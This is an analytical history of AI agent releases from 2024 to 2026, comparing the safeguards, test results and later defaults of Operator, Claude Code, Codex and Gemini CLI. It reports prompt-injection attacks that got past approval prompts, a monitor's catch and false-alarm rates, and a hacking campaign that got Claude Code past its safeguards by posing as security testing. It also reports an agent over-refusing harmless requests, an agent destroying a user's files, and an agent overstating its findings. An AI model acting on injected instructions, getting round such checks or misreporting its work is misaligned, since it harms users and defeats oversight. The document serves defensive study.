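At its developer conference in May 2025, Google opened Mariner to US subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a $249.99-a-month plan. By then the agent ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud instead of in the user's browser, and it could work on up to ten tasks at once. That change removed one of the original safeguards, since nobody can watch ten tasks closely. Google never turned Mariner into a mass-market product under that name. It used the project for testing and moved the technology into the Gemini app, Chrome and a computer-use model for developers.

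### Why Operator came later

In early January 2025, The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that concern about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's agent. The report spread mostly through summaries in other outlets. Frank Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* relayed an OpenAI employee's explanation that agents face more of these attacks than chatbots and can do far more damage once compromised.

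Landymore also relayed a second-hand claim that some OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Anthropic had acknowledged the danger of prompt injection but only advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data. The employees are unnamed, and it is unclear from Landymore's summary how many felt this way or whether any of them used the phrase "laissez faire".

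Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticized Anthropic in a post on X, but outlets report his wording differently. The Decoder quotes him as writing that OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for a similar release. TechBriefly's *OpenAI plans January launch for autonomous AI tool Operator* (2025) gives the phrase as "negative reactions". In both versions, he says that Anthropic released an agent without proper safeguards and that the public would have treated OpenAI worse for doing the same.

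Anthropic had trained Claude to recognize prompt injections, built filters against misuse and let two governments test the model, so Zaremba was wrong if he meant that it had no safeguards at all. The employees' narrower complaint was accurate, because Anthropic left developers to contain a hijacked agent, and Johann Rehberger's attack had already shown how easily someone could hijack one.

Zaremba may also have been right about the reception. TechBriefly noted that researchers, including former employees, had accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. Anthropic had a reputation for caution. But the companies' reputations don't show how safe either product was, and Zaremba was criticizing a competitor that had released its product before OpenAI did.

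OpenAI told its staff in November to expect Operator in January and released it on that schedule, which complicates the story of a delay. If prompt injection held the product back, it did so mostly before mid-November, or else the reports meant only that OpenAI was later than its rivals. The version for developers did slip. Bloomberg's source expected it in January too, but OpenAI did not release it until 11 March, and then explained at some length why an API carries extra risks.

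Neither of OpenAI's main launch documents mentions a delay, and engineering work alone could explain one. OpenAI had to train a new model and build a service that gave each user a browser in the cloud, whereas Anthropic's customers had to supply the computer themselves. Concern about prompt injection may also have contributed, since much of OpenAI's safety work on Operator addressed that problem.

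OpenAI did not wait for a solution to prompt injection, because there was none. In *AI's next leap requires intimate access to your digital life*, Willison (2025) reposted his comment to the Washington Post that language models are "inherently gullible", and asked how anyone could unleash them on ordinary people without enormous problems. Nearly a year later, an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) still expected prompt injection to be a long-term problem and doubted that agents of this kind were worth the risk for everyday users.

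### How Operator worked

Operator was a website where a subscriber typed a request and watched an agent carry it out in a browser window. OpenAI ran that browser, a copy of Chrome, on its own servers (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). Willison thought the interface looked very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration, but that Operator was much more of a finished product. At launch, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, who paid $200 a month, could use it.

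The model behind Operator, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), combined the vision of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, with reasoning that OpenAI developed through further training. Supervised learning on examples, including demonstrations by human trainers, taught the model to read a screen and click on the right element. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, taught it to reason about a task, correct its errors and cope with unexpected events.

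CUA then repeated the usual loop of taking a screenshot, reasoning and acting. It wrote out its reasoning at each step, considering earlier screenshots and actions, and continued until it judged the task complete or needed the user. The user could take over the browser at any time. OpenAI's staff took over in their launch demonstration to enter credit card details, so the agent did not have to handle them.

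OpenAI compared CUA both with the best earlier systems that used only a screen, mouse and keyboard, as CUA and Claude did, and with the best ones built specifically for browsing.

| Benchmark | CUA | Best earlier screen-and-mouse agent | Best earlier browsing agent | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 38.1% | 22.0% | not applicable | 72.4% |
| WebArena (copies of websites, run offline) | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
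| WebVoyager (live websites) | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | not given |

The 22.0% on OSWorld is Claude's score from October. CUA scored much higher, but longer runs may account for part of its lead. OpenAI noted that CUA's score rose when it was allowed more steps, and Claude's runs were limited to 50 steps. On WebVoyager, CUA only matched the best browsing agent and beat Mariner by three and a half points.

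OpenAI also tested CUA on the benchmark under looser conditions than customers would get. In an example OSWorld prompt that it published, OpenAI gave the model full authority to act and told it not to ask for confirmation, because nobody would be watching. Operator was supposed to ask in many such cases.

OpenAI also tried some everyday requests ten times each and published the results. Operator created a shopping list in a to-do app and built a Spotify playlist every time. It found a suitable house on the property site Redfin only three times out of ten. It found a London concert hall eight times out of ten when the user gave exact hours and suggested the site's filters, and three times without that help. It also struggled with text editing.

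Early reviewers found Operator slow. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, whose writer discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, described asking Operator to buy groceries in San Francisco. Operator tried to enter the shop's address as the delivery address, then reported that the location was still set to Des Moines and asked him for suggestions. He had to take over, log in and choose the shop himself. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) judged that Operator saved little time once the user had supervised it and filled in passwords.

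### How often Operator made mistakes

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published with the product, describes the company's safety work. OpenAI planned for three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a website that attacks the agent. Staff first tested the model without safeguards, standing by to intervene. Outside testers in 20 countries then tried to break the added safeguards, often on mock websites to avoid harming anyone. OpenAI conceded that using mock websites might have kept the testers from finding the worst cases.

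To measure ordinary mistakes, OpenAI ran the unprotected model on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes, but the other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe. The model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

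One hundred requests is a small sample, so five serious errors are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The rate for real customers would also depend on what they asked for. The test is still useful because it measures harm, which capability benchmarks don't. Failing to find a house on Redfin wastes a few minutes, but misdating a medication reminder may hurt somebody who thinks the agent has succeeded.

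OpenAI's main safeguard was the confirmation prompt. Its policy ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they were to reverse, and OpenAI trained the model to ask before steps such as sending an email, deleting calendar events or completing a purchase. On a set of 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI did not report how often the model asked unnecessarily.

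OpenAI estimated that confirmation prompts cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation. A 90% reduction in the five serious errors would leave roughly one in every 200 tasks. The estimate depends on users reading each prompt carefully. Someone who has told an agent to set a reminder may well approve it without checking the date.

OpenAI also designed Operator to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and it refused 94% of such requests in a synthetic test set that the company generated. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's rules barred customers from using Operator for automated stock trading or political campaigning. On sensitive websites such as email, Operator had a "watch mode" that paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Users therefore had to supervise it on these sites, which removed much of the convenience of having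 an agent.

Operator was also quick to refuse. It turned down 97% of requests in a test of harms specific to agents, such as buying illicit goods. But on OpenAI's standard test for chatbots, it complied with only 55% of harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious. By contrast, Anthropic had made the upgraded Claude more permissive in October.

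### How well Operator resisted prompt injection

OpenAI tested the model on 31 scenarios in which hidden or misleading instructions had fooled some earlier version of it. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no safeguards, and in 47% when OpenAI only added warnings to its standing instructions. The final model, which was also trained to resist such attacks, was susceptible in 23%.

That is still nearly one scenario in four, but OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one of them truly concerning. The percentages are a poor measure of the risk to a typical user. OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, but it already knew about those attacks, and a real attacker would look for a new one.

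OpenAI therefore added a second model, a monitor that watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible injection. The user then decided whether to continue. The monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts that OpenAI had collected from its testers, and the one it missed had not worked on Operator. It raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

False alarms, at one every 300 screens, are much more common than real attacks in normal browsing. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, a user would see more than 30 false alarms for each attack, and might get used to dismissing the alarms.

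After one session with testers turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share that the monitor caught from 79% to 99% within a day. OpenAI was right to cite this as proof that it could respond quickly, which is an advantage of running the service itself. But that single session had also found many attacks that the monitor missed. OpenAI wrote that robustness against adversaries was an open research problem and that it expected people to devise new injections.

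### Catastrophic risk

Like Anthropic, OpenAI checked whether letting a model use a computer raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if every risk was rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Operator inherited GPT-4o's ratings of medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran new tests in the two areas it thought computer use could plausibly affect.

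The first, on biological weapons, tested whether Operator could use online tools and suppliers for a step in making a biological agent. Operator succeeded in 1% of attempts across all the tasks. On a DNA supplier's website, it logged in and reached the order upload page in all ten attempts. When asked to find the Ebola virus genome and copy its first 60 letters, it also reached the right page in all ten attempts, but misread or miscounted the letters each time.

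In the other test, OpenAI checked whether Operator could acquire money and computing power and run copies of other AI models, giving it up to 400 steps per attempt. Operator rented a powerful machine online in 60% of attempts, and in 80% with more detailed prompts. It rarely completed tasks that involved code or a command line, because it tried to read long passwords and account numbers off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o working through text.

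OpenAI rated both risks low. The ratings were reasonable given these results, but they depended heavily on the model's clumsiness, which better training could remove. Anthropic had also released computer use partly by reasoning that its model was not yet good enough to be very dangerous.

### What each lab had published at launch

The three releases differed in who could use them, who ran the computer and what the lab disclosed about ordinary hazards.

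| | Claude computer use, October 2024 | Project Mariner, December 2024 | Operator, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Developers in general | Trusted testers | US subscribers at $200 a month |
| Where it ran | On a computer the developer supplied | In the tester's own browser | In a browser OpenAI hosted |
| Approval of risky actions | Recommended to developers | Built in | Built in |
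| Published rate of mistakes | None | None | 13 in 100, before safeguards |
| Published rate of successful injections | None | None | 23% of 31 known scenarios |

OpenAI disclosed much more than the other two about the everyday ways an agent can hurt its user. The launch-day version of its card included the injection figures. Google published the least about safety, though it also gave its agent to the most select group.

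Anthropic had been more open about its benchmark results and Claude's failures. It had also let the US and British AI Safety Institutes test the model, though they did not test its use of a screen. OpenAI's system card for Operator lists individuals and two contractors as testers, but no government body.

OpenAI was more careful than Anthropic about access and prompt injection. This is some evidence against the middle version of the structure claim, in which Anthropic may release first but does so more carefully. But OpenAI had three more months to prepare, and a public example of what happened to an agent released without such defences.

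### A developer tool and a consumer product

Anthropic's one apparent defence against the charge of carelessness was that it released computer use to developers, while OpenAI released Operator to consumers. Developers are better able to set up a sandbox and understand a warning about prompt injection. A subscriber ordering groceries may do neither, and will probably log the agent in to personal accounts.

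But a company that runs the product itself has much more control over it. OpenAI could block websites before Operator reached them, pause it on email pages, update the monitor within hours and review what customers were doing. The browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so a hijacked agent could misuse any account the user had logged in to, but not search the user's hard drive. Anthropic could filter the requests developers sent, but it did not control the computers the agents operated.

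Developers often build for other users, and anyone who built a service on computer use could pass the risk on to customers who had never seen Anthropic's warnings.

OpenAI made a similar case in March 2025, when it added a section to the system card about releasing CUA through its API. It warned that a successful prompt injection could do more harm through the API, because developers might run the model on their own machines. Developers could also rewrite the standing instructions, which made it easier to get around the model's refusals. They could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. The model was also less reliable outside a browser, as its OSWorld score showed.

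This suggests that API access was the riskier form of release in several respects, even though fewer people used it directly. OpenAI started with selected developers in its third to fifth usage tiers, which require a minimum amount of past spending. It supplied a ready-made container and recommended virtual machines and human oversight, much as Anthropic had done five months earlier. It also kept Operator's checks for suspected prompt injections and sensitive websites, which would warn developers. Anthropic's October release had no such access restrictions or warnings. Both companies otherwise relied on a sandbox that developers could choose not to use.

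Operator did not last long as a separate product. Its team and the team behind Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, joined to build ChatGPT agent, as members of both teams recounted in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*.

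## Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the other coding agents of 2025

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing coding agents in the same months as Mariner and Operator. Google announced one for selected testers in December 2024, Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April. By November 2025, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

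### The order of release

Programmers usually keep a project's files in a repository, which records every change, and many share their repositories through the website GitHub. Some coding agents run in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and work on files on the programmer's own computer. (CLI stands for command-line interface.) Others copy the repository to the lab's cloud, work on it there and return the changes.

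| Date | Agent | Where it ran | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2024 | Jules (Google) | Google's cloud | Trusted testers |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | User's terminal | Limited research preview, with a billed account |
| 16 April 2025 | Codex CLI (OpenAI) | User's terminal | Developers with an OpenAI account; open source |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | OpenAI's cloud | ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers |
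| 20 May 2025 | Jules (Google) | Google's cloud | Public beta, free within limits |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | User's terminal | General release |
| 25 June 2025 | Gemini CLI (Google) | User's terminal | Free preview with a Google account; open source |

Google was the first of the three to announce a coding agent, Jules, which could fix bugs in Python and JavaScript and prepare a pull request, a set of proposed changes for other programmers to review. *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024) promised wider access in early 2025. Google opened Jules to everyone, with no waitlist, on 20 May 2025 (Korevec, 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*). Jules left beta on 6 August with free and paid plans (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Google makes Jules, its AI coding agent, available to everyone*).

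Anthropic was the first of the three to release a coding agent to developers more widely. It called the release a limited research preview, but the limits were light in practice. Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, published installation instructions on the day of release that required two commands and a billed account. He warned that a long session could cost several dollars. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes the preview as a way to learn how developers use Claude for coding, so as to improve later models.

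OpenAI followed seven weeks later with Codex CLI, which Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, called the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, wrote that it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code. Google released its own terminal agent four months after Anthropic's. Willison (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, wrote that he had expected terminal tools to remain a niche and was surprised by how important they had become. He had since heard from many people who were spending hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code.

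### Earlier coding agents from other companies

Anthropic described Claude Code as its first agentic coding tool, not the first from any company. GitHub Copilot had suggested code to programmers since 2021. The original Copilot ran on an earlier OpenAI model, also named Codex, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025). Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, added an agent in 2024, and Copilot gained an agent mode in February 2025, a few weeks before Claude Code came out.

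Cognition, another start-up, announced Devin in March 2024 as an AI software engineer that could take on whole tasks, and made it generally available that December for $500 a month. Coding tools that ran in the terminal also existed before 2025. Aider, an open-source program first released in 2023, let a language model edit a repository from the command line and commit the results.

Several of these companies were Anthropic's customers. Anthropic quoted praise from Cursor and Cognition when it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the first Claude Code. With Claude Code, Anthropic entered a market that its customers had opened using its models. Programmers could already buy an agent that edited files and ran commands, so Claude Code did little to change what was available. Its early release is therefore weaker evidence against the strong version of the structure claim than the early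 release of computer use was.

### How a terminal agent fixes a bug

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) uses a real bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers, as an example. One astropy function works out which outputs of a combined mathematical model depend on which inputs. Given two independent straight-line models, it correctly reports that each output depends only on its own input. But if a programmer puts the pair inside a larger model, the function wrongly reports that each line's output depends on both inputs.

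Suppose an astronomer opens a terminal in the library's folder, starts Claude Code with its original settings and pastes in the bug report. The work might go like this:

1. The agent searches the repository for the function's name and opens the file that contains it. It does not need approval to read.
2. It writes a short script that builds the nested model, and asks to run it. The astronomer agrees, and the wrong answer appears, which confirms the bug.
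3. The agent finds a line that fills part of a table with ones instead of copying in the values already worked out for the inner pair. It shows the proposed correction and waits for approval.
4. It asks to run the library's tests. If one fails, the agent reads the error message, revises the code and tests again.
5. Once the tests pass, it asks to commit the change, which records it in the repository's history. Sending the commit to GitHub takes another command and another request.

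The correction is a single line, but the astronomer has had to approve about five actions. Users could reduce the interruptions by approving certain tools in advance. Anthropic explains in its documentation that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces these permission rules. This matters for prompt injection because even if hidden instructions change what the model tries to do, they should not be able to change what the program allows.

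A cloud agent goes through the same steps without stopping. Codex took one to 30 minutes per task, committed the changes in its own isolated copy of the repository, and cited test results and terminal logs so the user could check its work. The user then decided whether to open a pull request. Jules showed its plan before making changes and let the user alter it. With both agents, the user's main role was to approve the finished work, and OpenAI told users that they still had to review all the code themselves before running it.

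The astropy bug is also one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that labs most often used to compare coding agents in 2025. In December 2024, Google reported 51.8% for an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent generated hundreds of possible fixes for a problem and chose among them using existing tests and the model's own judgment. Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The labs ran the test differently, and OpenAI left out 23 problems that would not run on its systems.

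OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026 because a higher score no longer showed that a model was better at programming. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is hard to avoid when the bug reports and their fixes are public. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

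### The settings each agent started with

All three terminal agents asked the user before changing a file or running most commands. They differed in what happened when a user no longer wanted to approve each action.

| | Claude Code, February 2025 | Codex CLI, April 2025 | Gemini CLI, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default approval | Before edits and most commands | Before all edits and commands | Before edits and commands |
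| Built-in sandbox | None | In Full Auto mode, on Macs | Optional |
| Network access for commands | With approval | Off in Full Auto mode | With approval |
| Working without approval | A flag that skipped the prompts | Full Auto mode, inside the sandbox | "Yolo" mode, which turned on the sandbox |

Claude Code's flag was called "dangerously-skip-permissions". DevClass's *Anthropic previews Claude Code* suggested using it inside a container with no internet connection, and noted that leaving the agent unsupervised was otherwise risky. The name was a clear warning, but the flag did not create the container, so a user could still run the agent unsupervised on an ordinary work laptop.

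OpenAI built containment into Codex CLI, whose early documentation described three modes. "Suggest", the default, required approval for every edit and command. "Auto Edit" let the agent change files without approval, but not run commands. "Full Auto" let it do both, but cut it off from the network and confined it to the current folder.

The sandbox had a gap, however. Willison read the code on the day of release and found that it used a Mac feature called sandbox-exec, which Apple's own manual lists as deprecated. He saw no sign of a sandbox for other operating systems, although the standing instructions told the model that it was working in a "sandboxed, git-backed workspace". (Git is the program that records a repository's history.)

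Willison could check this because Codex CLI was open source. Gemini CLI was too, and in *Gemini CLI*, Mullen and Salva (2025) invited developers to read its code and verify its security. Open code lets outsiders compare a lab's description of its safeguards with what the program does, though it does not make an agent safe. Anthropic kept Claude Code's source closed, so it disclosed less on this point than either rival.

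The cloud agents also differed in their internet access. At first, OpenAI disabled the internet while Codex worked on a task, so the agent could use only the repository and any software the user had chosen beforehand. On 3 June it let users turn the connection on. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* quotes Altman's warning of "complex tradeoffs". OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists dangers including prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, and accidental inclusion of malicious software.

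Korevec wrote in Google's announcement that Jules "doesn't need a sandbox". Jules ran in a virtual machine, which is a kind of sandbox, so she apparently meant that it worked on real projects. The virtual machine protected the user's own computer but had internet access. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had hijacked Claude's computer use the previous autumn, showed that prompt injection could make Jules send data out.

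Anthropic's default was about as careful as its rivals', but, as with computer use, Anthropic only recommended the containment that OpenAI built in. OpenAI's protection was incomplete, and OpenAI had Claude Code to learn from, but the comparison still does not support the middle version of the structure claim.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model the company deployed under ASL-3, the stricter tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

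Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to prepare the safeguards before it knew that it needed them, partly to gain practice.

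For deployment, Anthropic focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past all of a system's safeguards. It added classifiers that scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. It also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders who reported effective jailbreaks, and exempted vetted organizations from some of the blocking.

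To protect the model's weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorize certain actions.

The safeguards dealt with weapons information and stolen weights, not approval prompts or sandboxes, so they did not restrict what Claude Code did on a programmer's computer. The classifiers might stop somebody who asked Opus 4 for help with a pathogen, but they would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder. Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2 because it had improved less on the weapons tests, so a programmer could run the same agent with a model at either level.

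An agent's skills did matter to the decision in one way, because Anthropic listed better tool use and multi-step work among the advances Opus 4 showed in its weapons-related tests. A model that can work on a software project for hours may also be able to guide someone through a long laboratory procedure.

The episode supports the weak version of the claim about corporate structure. Anthropic accepted extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests to guard against a danger it had not confirmed. It did so at a catastrophic-risk threshold covered by its written policy, which did not stop the release.

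### Vulnerabilities and accidents in 2025

Security researchers found ways around the approval prompt in all three terminal agents within months. Tracebit, a security firm, found one in Gemini CLI two days after the launch. Instructions hidden in a project's text files could get the agent to run a harmful command, because the program treated it as a harmless one the user had already approved. Google released a fix about a month later.

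Claude Code had flaws of the same kind. In August 2025 the security firm Cymulate disclosed two that Anthropic had already fixed. One let a specially written command run without approval, and the other let the agent reach files outside its permitted folder. Rehberger separately showed that Claude Code could leak private data through network tools that needed no approval.

Researchers at Check Point found that a settings file inside a repository could make Codex CLI run commands as soon as a developer started it there. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and Check Point published its findings that December.

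Most of these attacks began with a repository that somebody else controlled. Programmers routinely download strangers' projects, often just to see how they work, and a coding agent is useful because it reads everything in them. Most of the flaws were ordinary programming errors in the software around the model. The companies could fix those in weeks, but not the model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads, so the surrounding software has to be reliable.

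The labs later made it harder for a repository to weaken an agent's safeguards. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would switch off approval prompts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's default sandbox stops the agent from changing the folders that hold a project's Codex settings and commit history. As a result, the agent in the astropy example could edit and test the code freely but would have to ask before committing the change.

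Agents also did damage without an attacker. In July 2025 a product manager asked Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and destroyed the files by trying to move them. Confirmation prompts offer little protection against this, since each command looks reasonable to a user who thinks the folder exists.

### Misuse of Claude Code

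In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and to extort money from them. The agent helped find weak points, get into networks and decide which data to take. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect similar activity.

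In November, Anthropic reported a more ambitious case, which it had detected in mid-September. It said that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of the targets.

The attackers had built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

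Some outside security researchers doubted the estimate. Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to identify the attack in their own records, and a company that sells AI has some interest in making its product look powerful. But the report was also embarrassing for Anthropic, because the attackers had persuaded its agent to do the work despite its safeguards.

Approval prompts and sandboxes do not stop this kind of misuse, because the attacker is the user and will approve everything. The lab has to rely on the model's refusals and its own account monitoring. OpenAI had trained the model behind its cloud Codex to refuse requests for malicious software while still helping with legitimate work that uses similar techniques. The attackers in the November case exploited that overlap by presenting their work as a security test.

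Both cases also involved cyber operations, for which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold. Anthropic had released computer use after judging that it would add little to a serious attacker's abilities. Less than a year later, a different kind of agent was doing most of the work in what Anthropic believed was a state's hacking campaign.

Anthropic published both cases itself, in considerable detail. This is some evidence for the middle version of the structure claim, under which disclosing failures counts as a form of restraint. But it doesn't set Anthropic apart, because OpenAI and Google also publish reports on how hackers use their models. The reports include only what each company noticed and chose to announce, so they don't show that criminals preferred Claude Code to its rivals.

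### How the defaults changed by late 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two to relax its default. By late August 2025, it had replaced "Suggest" with "Auto", which lets Codex edit files and run commands in the current folder without asking. Codex must still ask before working outside that folder or using the network. For projects without version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode.

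The sandbox became stronger over the same period, and by June 2026 Codex had one for Macs, Linux and Windows. OpenAI also switched web searches to a stored index by default, so that the agent would read fewer live pages written by attackers. With these changes, protection depended on the operating system rather than the user's attention. A user can still turn off both the sandbox and the approvals with a flag nicknamed "yolo", which OpenAI labels as an elevated risk.

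Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 and said it cut permission prompts by 84% internally. In early 2026 it reported that people working without a sandbox approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. Among them, new users had every request approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

A 93% approval rate could mean either that nearly all the requests were harmless or that people had stopped reading them. Anthropic took approval fatigue seriously, and its other data suggest that experienced users change how they supervise. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many were apparently watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong instead of approving each step, which only works for users who stay at the screen.

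In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the feature, which was introduced in March 2026 as an optional research preview for Team plan customers. The reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, affect systems it does not recognize, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. If a check on Anthropic's servers returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

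In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The second figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could be roughly 10 to 30%. Using the reviewer is plainly safer than skipping all checks, as many experienced users did. It is probably worse than having a person read every request carefully, but Anthropic did not measure how many dangerous requests its users caught.

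By late November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the built-in default for terminal sessions on every plan, having started with individual and Team subscribers. Organizations using its configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and advises against replacing review with it on sensitive work.

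Both companies moved from asking permission for nearly everything to letting the agent work unless something looked risky. OpenAI made a sandbox the default and an AI reviewer optional, while Anthropic did the reverse. The sandbox is the stronger protection because the operating system blocks connections regardless of what hostile text the agent reads, whereas an AI reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. However, only the reviewer can catch harm inside the permitted folder.

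On 19 May 2026, Google announced that it would replace Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI, which was built to run several agents in the background (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026, *An important update*). Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual users on 18 June but kept it available to businesses.

### Revenue and use

Claude Code grew quickly after its general release. Anthropic measures the product's sales as run-rate revenue, which projects recent income over a full year. This was above $500 million by the start of September 2025, $1 billion in November, and more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was then $14 billion, so Claude Code, which had been a research preview a year earlier, accounted for a little under a fifth of it.

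OpenAI has published user numbers more readily than revenue. In February 2026 it said more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month, and in March it claimed over two million weekly users. Google claimed "millions of users" for Gemini CLI when it announced the replacement. These counts are not comparable with one another or with Anthropic's revenue, because some users pay nothing and others spend hundreds of dollars a month.

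Anthropic's directors and trustees have a public benefit to weigh, but Claude Code's growth made it harder to act on. Withdrawing Claude Code in February 2025 would have disappointed some testers. A year later, it would have put billions of dollars of annual revenue at risk, and programmers could have switched to Codex the same day.

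## Agents in consumers' browsers and on their desktops, July 2025 to spring 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI extended its browser agent from a $200-a-month subscription to its ordinary $20 plan. Over the next nine months, all three labs released agents that worked in browsers where people stay logged in to their email and shopping accounts. OpenAI's browser agents reached the wider public well before Anthropic's, but Anthropic went further on the desktop by letting Claude operate its subscribers' own Macs.

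| Date | Product | Where it acted | Who could use it at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | A computer OpenAI hosted | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, except in the European Economic Area and Switzerland |
| 25 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | The user's own browser | 1,000 Max subscribers |
| 7 October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | A browser the developer supplied | Developers |
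| 21 October 2025 | Agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | The user's own browser, on Macs | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers |
| 12 January 2026 | Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Folders the user chose, on Macs | Max subscribers |
| 28 January 2026 | Auto browse in Chrome (Google) | The user's own browser | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US |
| 23 March 2026 | Claude's desktop control (Anthropic) | The user's own Mac | Pro and Max subscribers |

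### OpenAI opens its agent to ordinary subscribers

ChatGPT agent combined Operator with Deep Research. It ran on a virtual computer and could switch between a browser it operated by sight, a simpler text-only browser, and a terminal. Users could also connect it to services such as Gmail and GitHub. To prepare someone for the day's meetings, it might read their connected calendar, look up news about each client and write a set of slides.

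The connections only let the agent read data, so to send an email or change a booking, it had to use the website after the user had logged in. OpenAI limited Pro subscribers to 400 messages a month and subscribers on other paid plans to 40 (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Enterprise and Edu customers got access on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and larger audience made the agent riskier overall than Operator, even with stronger safeguards. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so a hijacked agent could not leak it, and limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets. It also kept Operator's watch mode for sensitive websites.

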